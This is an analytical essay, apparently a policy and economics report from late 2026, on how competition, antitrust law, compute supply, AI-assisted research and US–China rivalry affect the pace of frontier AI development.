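On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI* describes it as a commitment to regulate and supervise themselves. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. These measures may make a company more careful, but it could adopt them all and still develop AI as fast as it can.

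The proposals that followed in November came closer to a common rule. Anthropic had begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, and Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Under that rule, a company that produced a new model every four months would spend between half and three quarters of its time working with the previous one. If AI already accounts for much of the pace of development, as METR's work suggests, the wait could slow it noticeably.

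OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds, with developers required to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next words of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

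Any such rule needs inspectors, and rivalry makes companies reluctant to let them see everything. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. This matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress has more to gain by breaking away.

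### The antitrust problem

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma could escape it by signing a contract to go slowly. In the United States, such a contract may be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal regardless of any justification. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

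A court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, because competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. If it did, it would be unlikely to accept the companies' concern for safety as a justification. An agreement to share safety research would look much less like a restriction of output if each company still set its own timetable.

Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

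Felstead argues that even a weak threat of prosecution can deter companies from useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests, incident reports and an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. As early as 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what cooperation was allowed.

Consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in September 2026. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports that four customers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they believe will delay improvements to their paid subscriptions. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. Executives who publicly praise each other's essays have not necessarily made a deal, and a company that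 slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November, does not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

Congress could remove the antitrust problem by setting the speed limit itself, because companies would then be following a law instead of a private agreement. It could also exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law, but few of the Chamber's experts wanted that. Most preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, which can review a proposed agreement in advance. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

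### The objection from smaller companies

Smaller developers fear that a joint slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most compute, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals that were shut out would have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

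Whether the rule favours the leader depends on how it works. A freeze on all developers would favour whoever was ahead when it began and keep Bellamy's institute six months behind. A limit on models above a certain capability would let developers who were behind catch up until they reached the limit. Amodei's waiting period would likewise apply to models that advance the frontier, so a company six months behind could keep working at full speed.

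But small companies could still suffer if the rules were expensive to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, argues that the leading companies can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules themselves, according to Freedom Bunker.

Theory also gives some support to the suspicion that the leaders are acting out of self-interest. In the patent-race models, firms that slow down together make more profit even if the invention is harmless, so a company's support for a common rule doesn't prove that it fears its technology. If the support is sincere, though, it suggests that the company would slow down if its rivals did.

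### Signs that the race is not so simple

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper by University of Maryland researchers, found that major launches of AI assistants tended to coincide with growth in the whole category. It used worldwide app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, and found little evidence that the leading ones took users directly from one another. This differs from the simplest picture of a race, in which each launch takes customers from the other companies.

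This suggests that business stealing was weaker among consumers than Gan's model assumes, at least in those years, though it may not have been weak overall. People could choose only one assistant to try first, so companies could compete for newcomers without losing existing users. App-store data also leave out businesses that build AI models into their own software, and these customers may switch more readily. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges worried some start-ups that buy from the two companies. Once most people have an assistant, a company will find it harder to grow without taking business from its rivals.

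Companies have also kept finished models off the market. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, after finding that the model could discover and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. A company that cared only about beating its rivals to market would not have waited. But Anthropic could still use the model in its own research, so withholding it from customers may not have delayed the next model.

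Regulation, too, has delayed releases more clearly than it has slowed development. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, another study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data-protection law. Most of the others had causes such as a shortage of compute or a lack of support for local languages. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases in the EU, about 26%.

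The longest wait for a leading model was for Claude 3 Opus, which topped Epoch's index in early 2024. People in the EU could not use it through Anthropic's website until 71 days after Americans could, though European software developers had access from the start. The delay did not affect when Anthropic built the model or how high it scored. A company can respond to a rule about selling in Europe by selling elsewhere first, but it could not avoid an American limit on training, or Amodei's waiting period, without moving its research abroad.

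## Money, chips and ideas as limits on speed

A company that wants to go faster than its rivals still needs chips and better ways of using them. Researchers combine the two into what they call effective compute. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, effective compute triples without anyone buying a chip. Growth in effective compute is therefore growth in training compute multiplied by growth in efficiency.

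Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The best-known estimate of efficiency gains from better training methods, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is threefold a year. Multiplying the two suggests that this year's best model should be about as capable as one that used last year's methods and 15 times last year's compute.

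### How uncertain the efficiency figure is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same fivefold figure for compute but gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year for efficiency. Other estimates of efficiency gains vary far more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds gains of 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, gives a central estimate of 6, with a range of 1 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses 10, including the later stages of training, and thinks anything from 2 to 50 is plausible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

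| Efficiency gain per year | Estimate from | Growth in effective compute | How much slower capability would rise if compute stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 8 times | 77% |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 15 times | 59% |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 30 times | 47% |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 50 times | 41% |
| 60 times | MIRI, top of its range | 300 times | 28% |

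The last column assumes that capability rises by the same number of points each time effective compute doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope that implies about 4.5 points on Epoch's index per doubling. At that rate, a 15-fold annual increase in effective compute would add 17.6 points a year, somewhat more than the 14 points that Epoch observes. A 14-point gain would require only about 8.6-fold growth. If training compute grew fivefold, efficiency grew just 1.7-fold. If training compute hardly grew, efficiency grew nearly 8.6-fold. Ho noted in February 2026 that capability had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which favours the higher figure for efficiency.

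The two factors are also hard to separate, because some methods bring most of their benefit only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. The advantage would exceed 20,000-fold in runs of 10²³ calculations, but that estimate extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. A developer that buys more chips may therefore gain efficiency without inventing anything, and efficiency gains might also slow if compute stopped growing.

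Money also pays for finding new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the rest. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the gain in efficiency, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. But some ideas change the pace far more than their cost suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models.

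### Who pays

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. That was 77% more than in 2025. Much of this money goes into data centres for AI, both to train new models and to serve customers.

The leading developers' revenue is growing quickly but is much smaller than the four companies' capital spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next three months. Later reports, which rely on unnamed sources, put Anthropic above $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters) and OpenAI near $70 billion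 in September (Axios). Together, these would be less than a fifth of the four companies' capital spending.

Investors fill most of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations and much less on current revenue. The four technology companies long paid for data centres out of profits from advertising, software and retail. In June, however, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of those four and Oracle would probably exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they will have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference.

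These five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they make many of the decisions about how much to build. They don't all need a particular developer to win. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*), so it gains little when one takes customers from the other, yet it is among the largest spenders. Rivalry may still drive its spending, because it competes with Microsoft and Google to rent out computing, but this is separate from the competition to have the best model.

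### What a developer without rivals would spend

Suppose a sole developer could spend an extra $40 billion to release a new generation of AI six months earlier, and the new generation would earn it $150 billion a year. If the developer earns nothing yet, the six months are worth $75 billion, so it spends the money. If its existing models already earn $90 billion a year and the new ones would replace them, the six months add only $30 billion, so it waits.

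If there is a rival, price competition cuts the leader's profit to $60 billion a year, but whoever arrives first leads for two years while the other earns nothing. Arriving first is therefore worth $120 billion, so both developers spend the money, even though the industry earns less than a monopolist would.

AI developers still have relatively little existing profit to lose. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that many companies entered a market worth only about $3 billion in 2023 because they expected enormous rewards later. They cite forecasts that AI would underpin 7% to 10% of world output within a decade. Even a sole developer with those expectations would have good reason to invest heavily today. That incentive would weaken as its income grew, so rivalry may affect the pace of development more in a few years than it does now.

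A sole developer could also get the same result for less money. Several companies now repeat each other's experiments, which it would run only once, and it could stop subsidising free users. It would charge more. Korinek and Vipra describe 2024 prices as barely covering the cost of running the models. Higher prices would reduce the use of AI, so the developer would need fewer data centres.

A budget cut would slow the frontier by a smaller proportion than the cut itself. If each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points to the index, halving compute once would set the frontier back by about four months. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, and efficiency still tripled, the index would rise 19% more slowly. If a shortage of experiments also reduced efficiency growth from threefold to twofold, the index would rise 34% more slowly. Nobody knows how far a sole developer would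 cut its budget, but cuts of this kind would be large for an industry that is still expanding.

### When Chinese rivals caught up

A rival's success could frighten investors away or persuade companies to spend more. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both came close to the best American models, and their releases offer a rough test. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how share prices moved over the few days when investors reacted to each release.

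| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Index of semiconductor companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (China) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (China) | No data | −17.1% |

If investors had expected a strong rival to make everyone else buy more chips, Nvidia's shares should have risen. But R1's reported training cost also suggested that the industry might need far fewer chips. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the model R1 was built on, excluding earlier research, when outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. Analysts later doubted DeepSeek's figure.

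Kimi K3 is a better test of rivalry because it brought no such surprise. Running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nvidia's shares fell much less this time, and the largest falls were among other Chinese developers, which Taboga thinks were least protected from another supplier. But companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not claim to have isolated the effect of either model.

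Spending rose after the initial fall in share prices. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Use of AI grew even faster. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of that traffic going to the closed models of the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%, but traffic to those models still grew nearly fortyfold.

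DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable rival, clearly did not stop the investment boom, but it is less clear whether R1 enlarged the boom. Companies may have spent more because they feared DeepSeek or because cheaper AI attracted more use. A developer with no competitors would also have had the second reason to spend more if it had found the same savings. The American response to Kimi K3 is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 only a few days later, too soon for Kimi K3 to have affected more than the release date.

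### Memory, power and building time

Within days of releasing Kimi K3, a competitive model, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them all. American export controls make this shortage worse for Chinese companies.

American developers face limits too, though at a larger scale. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from three manufacturers, and a new memory factory takes years to build. A data centre may also need more power than the local grid has. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its capital cost at $35 billion. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and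 colleagues.

Building time delays the effect of a decision to race. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Epoch forecasts, in its newsletter *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that no site will be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A developer alarmed by a rival in late 2026 could rent more of the existing capacity, but it could not build a larger site in time for its next model.

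The computing power of the AI chips that companies add each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The earlier surge followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, so chipmakers could respond quickly when the industry was small. Supply can still grow quickly in places. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Some of that growth could have come at the expense of other chips, since many designs need the same factories and memory.

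The largest training runs can't grow fivefold a year for long if new capacity grows only 2.5-fold, because their share of it would double every year. If the largest run used 5% of one year's new capacity, the largest run five years later would need more than all of that year's. If training compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year while efficiency tripled, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold rather than 15-fold, and capability would rise about a quarter more slowly, however hard developers competed.

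When supply is fixed, more competition raises prices. If factories can make ten million AI chips this year and buyers will pay $30,000 each, the industry spends $300 billion. If two more developers join the bidding and the price rises to $40,000, the industry spends $400 billion on the same ten million chips. Measured by spending, effort has grown by a third, but no additional research gets done. The higher price does pay for new factories, which increase supply a few years later, and it moves chips towards whoever expects to profit most from them. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although SpaceXAI, a competitor, owns it.

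### One laboratory or three

When compute is scarce, dividing it among rivals slows each of them down. Suppose that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so that a laboratory needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. If three equal laboratories merged, the new one would have three times the compute of each and work √3, or about 1.7, times as fast. It could also put all its chips into a single training run, for a one-time gain of about seven points on Epoch's index, or six months of progress. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also predicts that pooling compute would speed up development, but warns that other effects could cancel the gain.

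The figure of 1.7 assumes that the three laboratories were making the same discoveries in secret before the merger. If they were instead making different discoveries and sharing all of them, each would have advanced at a speed of 3, and the merger would slow them down. Merged and separate laboratories advance equally fast when each separate laboratory learns about 37% of what its two rivals discover, because 1 + 2 × 0.37 is about 1.7. AI companies learn a good deal from each other, but nobody has measured how much.

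Separate laboratories also try different methods. If three methods each have an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66%. A merged laboratory could try all three, but its managers would have less reason to persist with a method they doubted if no competitor could prove them wrong. The design that transformers replaced was once standard, and a single laboratory might have spent years improving it.

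With less competition, the merged laboratory might also use less compute for research. If it cut its research compute by two thirds, its speed would fall back to 1, the same as each of the three laboratories before the merger. A cut of that size is quite possible in Gan's model, where going from three rivals to two reduces the research share from 50% of compute to 11%. The effect of a merger on speed therefore depends on how much the laboratories duplicate each other's work and how much of their effort comes from fear of losing. Neither is known well enough to say whether a merger would increase speed.

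### AI's own contribution

METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research. More capable AI helps to find better methods, which in turn make AI more capable. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate without more researchers or compute.

AI progress accelerates on its own if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1 because both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much efficiency adds to capability, which they put at 6.5 when they measure capability with Epoch's index. The third is how much research effort increases with each point on the index. Given the first two values, each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort for progress to accelerate on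 its own.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback loop is getting stronger.

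This conclusion depends on how fast efficiency grows, which is uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. The threshold equals the estimate when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months, and counting that growth would raise the threshold again.

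The companies' own measures are hard to translate into research progress. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note on this figure, METR (2026) treats research as a combination of coding and other work. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the coding, eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

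Records of actual work also point to a growing contribution. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch also finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, though this measures usage rather than discoveries, and some of that usage may bring little benefit.

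AI has had less success where people have already found the easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six AI models a small language-model training task that volunteers had already made 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each model could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small further improvements. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, for each additional 1% improvement.

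Faster coding may also leave researchers waiting for chips. An AI system can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but a laboratory still needs compute to run them. Globaia reports that METR changed its view of the bottlenecks at Anthropic several times during its assessment. If experiments are the main bottleneck, AI assistance will make compute more valuable and intensify competition for it, but research won't speed up as much as coding does.

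Rivals may strengthen the loop of AI self-improvement without intending to. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole field accelerate by itself, even though no single organisation could do so alone. Keeping methods secret would then slow the whole field, including the companies that kept their methods secret.

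## What the comparison between states shows

Countries organise AI development differently, so comparing them might show how much market competition matters. In the United States, competing companies build frontier AI with private money, while in the Gulf states governments own or fund most of the developers. If competition between sellers were essential, the Gulf states should lag even when they had as many chips as anyone else.

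| | Who decides to build | Who pays | What the state can stop | How far behind the best-known national models are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Private companies | Investors and large technology companies | Chip exports, but developers need no licence to train a model | At the frontier |
| China | Private companies, within central plans | Investors, parent companies and local governments | Public chatbots and purchases of foreign chips | Four to nine months, depending on the measure |
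| United Arab Emirates | Institutes and companies backed by the state | The state and its investment funds | Almost any domestic project | About six months, by a developer's own estimate |
| European Union | Private companies | Investors, with some public money for computing | Sales of a dangerous model in Europe | About seven months in May 2025 |

The Emirati government can pay for a model without expecting a profit, but the US limits how many advanced chips it can get. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Gulf funds have also bought stakes in American developers, including OpenAI, so some of their money helps advance the frontier that Gulf laboratories are trying to reach.

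The European Union has broad legal powers over AI but few leading developers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to withdraw a very capable model that poses a serious risk from the European market. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored 134.9, almost the same as a model Anthropic had released seven months earlier.

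### How far behind China is

American models led on all the 2026 measures below, but the size of the lead depends on the test. Some researchers measure the lead by how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese one does now. Epoch AI does this with its index, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) does it with benchmarks in five domains.

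Others compare models' scores. Business Today (2026) reports the comparison in Stanford University's annual AI Index, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports one based on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* uses an index by the company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, compares only the ability to attack computer systems.

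| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 2023 to December 2025 | China 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | US ahead by 2.7% |
| CAISI's benchmarks | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
| Simulated attack on a company network | July 2026 | US models 28.5 steps out of 32, Kimi K3 17 |
| LiveBench | October 2026 | US 83.4, China 81.1 |
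| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | US 65, China 47 |

Models with similar ratings can differ greatly on harder tasks. The 2025 edition of Stanford's report took its comparison from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. If the 2026 figure has the same basis, a 2.7% lead on a rating of about 1,500 is 40 points, which means users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. People asking everyday questions may hardly notice the difference. The gap was much larger when the British and American testers asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

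The size of a gap can also differ depending on whether it is measured in months or points. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right because progress is uneven. If the frontier jumps six points in a week, a follower falls six points further behind but only a week further behind in time. Epoch AI is comparing open and closed models rather than countries, although most of the leading open models are Chinese.

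Tom's Hardware's own estimate of the gap in late November is nine months. It also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so some of the gap on its index may come from the new tests. The broader measures support a lag of roughly six to eight months for most of 2026, though Kimi K3 briefly came closer in July.

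### Competition inside China

Private companies build China's leading AI models and compete fiercely on price, though people sometimes describe the country's AI effort as a state programme. According to The Business Times, the Chinese market has more than 1,100 large language models, and an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the industry could stay unprofitable until 2030. DeepSeek and Tencent offer their chatbots for free. Developers also depend on private investors. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019. When it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, according to CAISI.

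Local governments compete as well. Rapley (2025) describes provinces trying to meet national growth targets by steering resources to local companies, which then have to compete for customers. He compares this to China's car industry, which has more than 100 competing makers. The central government curbs owners who become too powerful, so a winner can't easily use political influence to shut out rivals. His essay is an opinion piece and makes the system sound tidier than it probably is, but the price war fits his description.

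China's central government sets goals and provides some money. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027. A state-backed AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), around 1% of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

Beijing also slows its own companies in some ways. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security review before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The chatbot must also uphold "core socialist values". The rules don't cover models that a company keeps for internal use, so they can delay a release without delaying the research behind it. In 2025, regulators told companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. This suggests that the government had priorities other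 than getting the best possible model as soon as possible.

China therefore has more sellers than the United States and probably fiercer price competition, yet its best models are behind. This counts against the claim that more competition always puts a country ahead. It can't show that competition slows Chinese developers, because they also have far fewer good chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT.

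The best evidence on how the Chinese state affects AI companies comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied companies that sell software to Chinese police forces. These companies often gain access to police video while doing the work. Some forces have many more cameras than others, so similar contracts can bring very different amounts of data. The economists compared companies' output before and after they won a contract, and found that it changed more when the police had many cameras. Companies with these data-rich contracts went on to release considerably more software for commercial customers.

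Both groups of companies sold to the police, so the difference suggests the data mattered, not only the money. A state can evidently speed up private companies without taking them over, by giving them something they can't buy. But street-camera video is of little use for training a model to write software, and the study counted new products, which don't necessarily advance the frontier. For a frontier developer, the equivalent help would probably be cheap computing power.

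### What China's leaders want

Rapley thinks China's leaders mainly want to put existing AI into affordable products and spread them through the economy, while American companies bet on a radical new technology. American officials often assume instead that China's leaders are trying to build general AI before the United States does. China's AI Plus plan supports Rapley's view, since its targets are for how many people and businesses use AI.

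Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest to them that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have created almost all of the story that China is racing. The publication of Chinese models is good evidence for their view, because a government in a desperate race would be unlikely to let its companies give their best work to the other side.

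Some Chinese developers openly want to build general AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive spoke of reaching superintelligence. China's army also wants AI, so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

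China's shortage of chips makes its leaders' intentions harder to read. A government that can't buy enough computing power for the largest training runs has good reason to emphasise useful applications, whatever it would prefer. If China's leaders kept that emphasis once their companies could get plenty of advanced chips, that would be much stronger evidence that they don't want a race.

### Whether state rivalry speeds development

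President Trump argues that a slowdown would help China. "The only one that is happy about it is China," he wrote in September, according to NPR. Rendall and colleagues report similar arguments from industry. In August, Mark Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". These statements could mean that fear of China speeds up development, or that people who want to go fast anyway use China as an acceptable justification.

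The American government has left frontier models to private companies. If fear of China were a major source of effort, one would expect the government to pay for a large programme of its own. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build general AI, but when Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, the promised $500 billion was to come from OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors. The Genesis Mission, which he launched that November, is government-led, but it uses AI to speed up research at national laboratories and doesn't aim to build the most capable general model.

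The US government has also allowed Nvidia to export H200 chips to China under licence, which gives China some of the means to catch up. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may believe this, but the argument also serves Nvidia's commercial interests very well.

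Policy then tightened in November 2026. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. In the same week, Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes divisions within the Trump administration over the curbs.

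Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips. The November rule took effect on the 19th, eight days before that article appeared, so it can't explain much of the gap between models trained months earlier. If the rule works as intended, it will mainly affect how closely China follows in 2027.

Slowing the follower needn't slow the leader. It could ease the pressure at the frontier, though, because a country with a longer lead has more time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this argument in 2024 to recommend a race. He wrote that America could build "a healthy lead" and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the present administration has shown little interest in using a lead that way. They add that China might respond with force if it thought it was about to lose permanently.

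State rivalry probably affects the pace most by making it harder for states to agree on a common rule, which it can do without any government spending. In Gan's model, a common rule stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69, so if fear of a rival prevented such a rule, that fear would account for much of the speed. But Trump might reject the rule even if China had no AI companies. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling the technology "almost completely good". Fear of China makes his position easier to defend in Congress, but it isn't clear that it has any other effect.

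### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

If the American and Chinese governments could bind each other, the argument that slowing down would help China would be much weaker. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. In the American version, the talks are a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, and another exchange is promised "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, they are an "AI Dialogue", with an exchange "in November".

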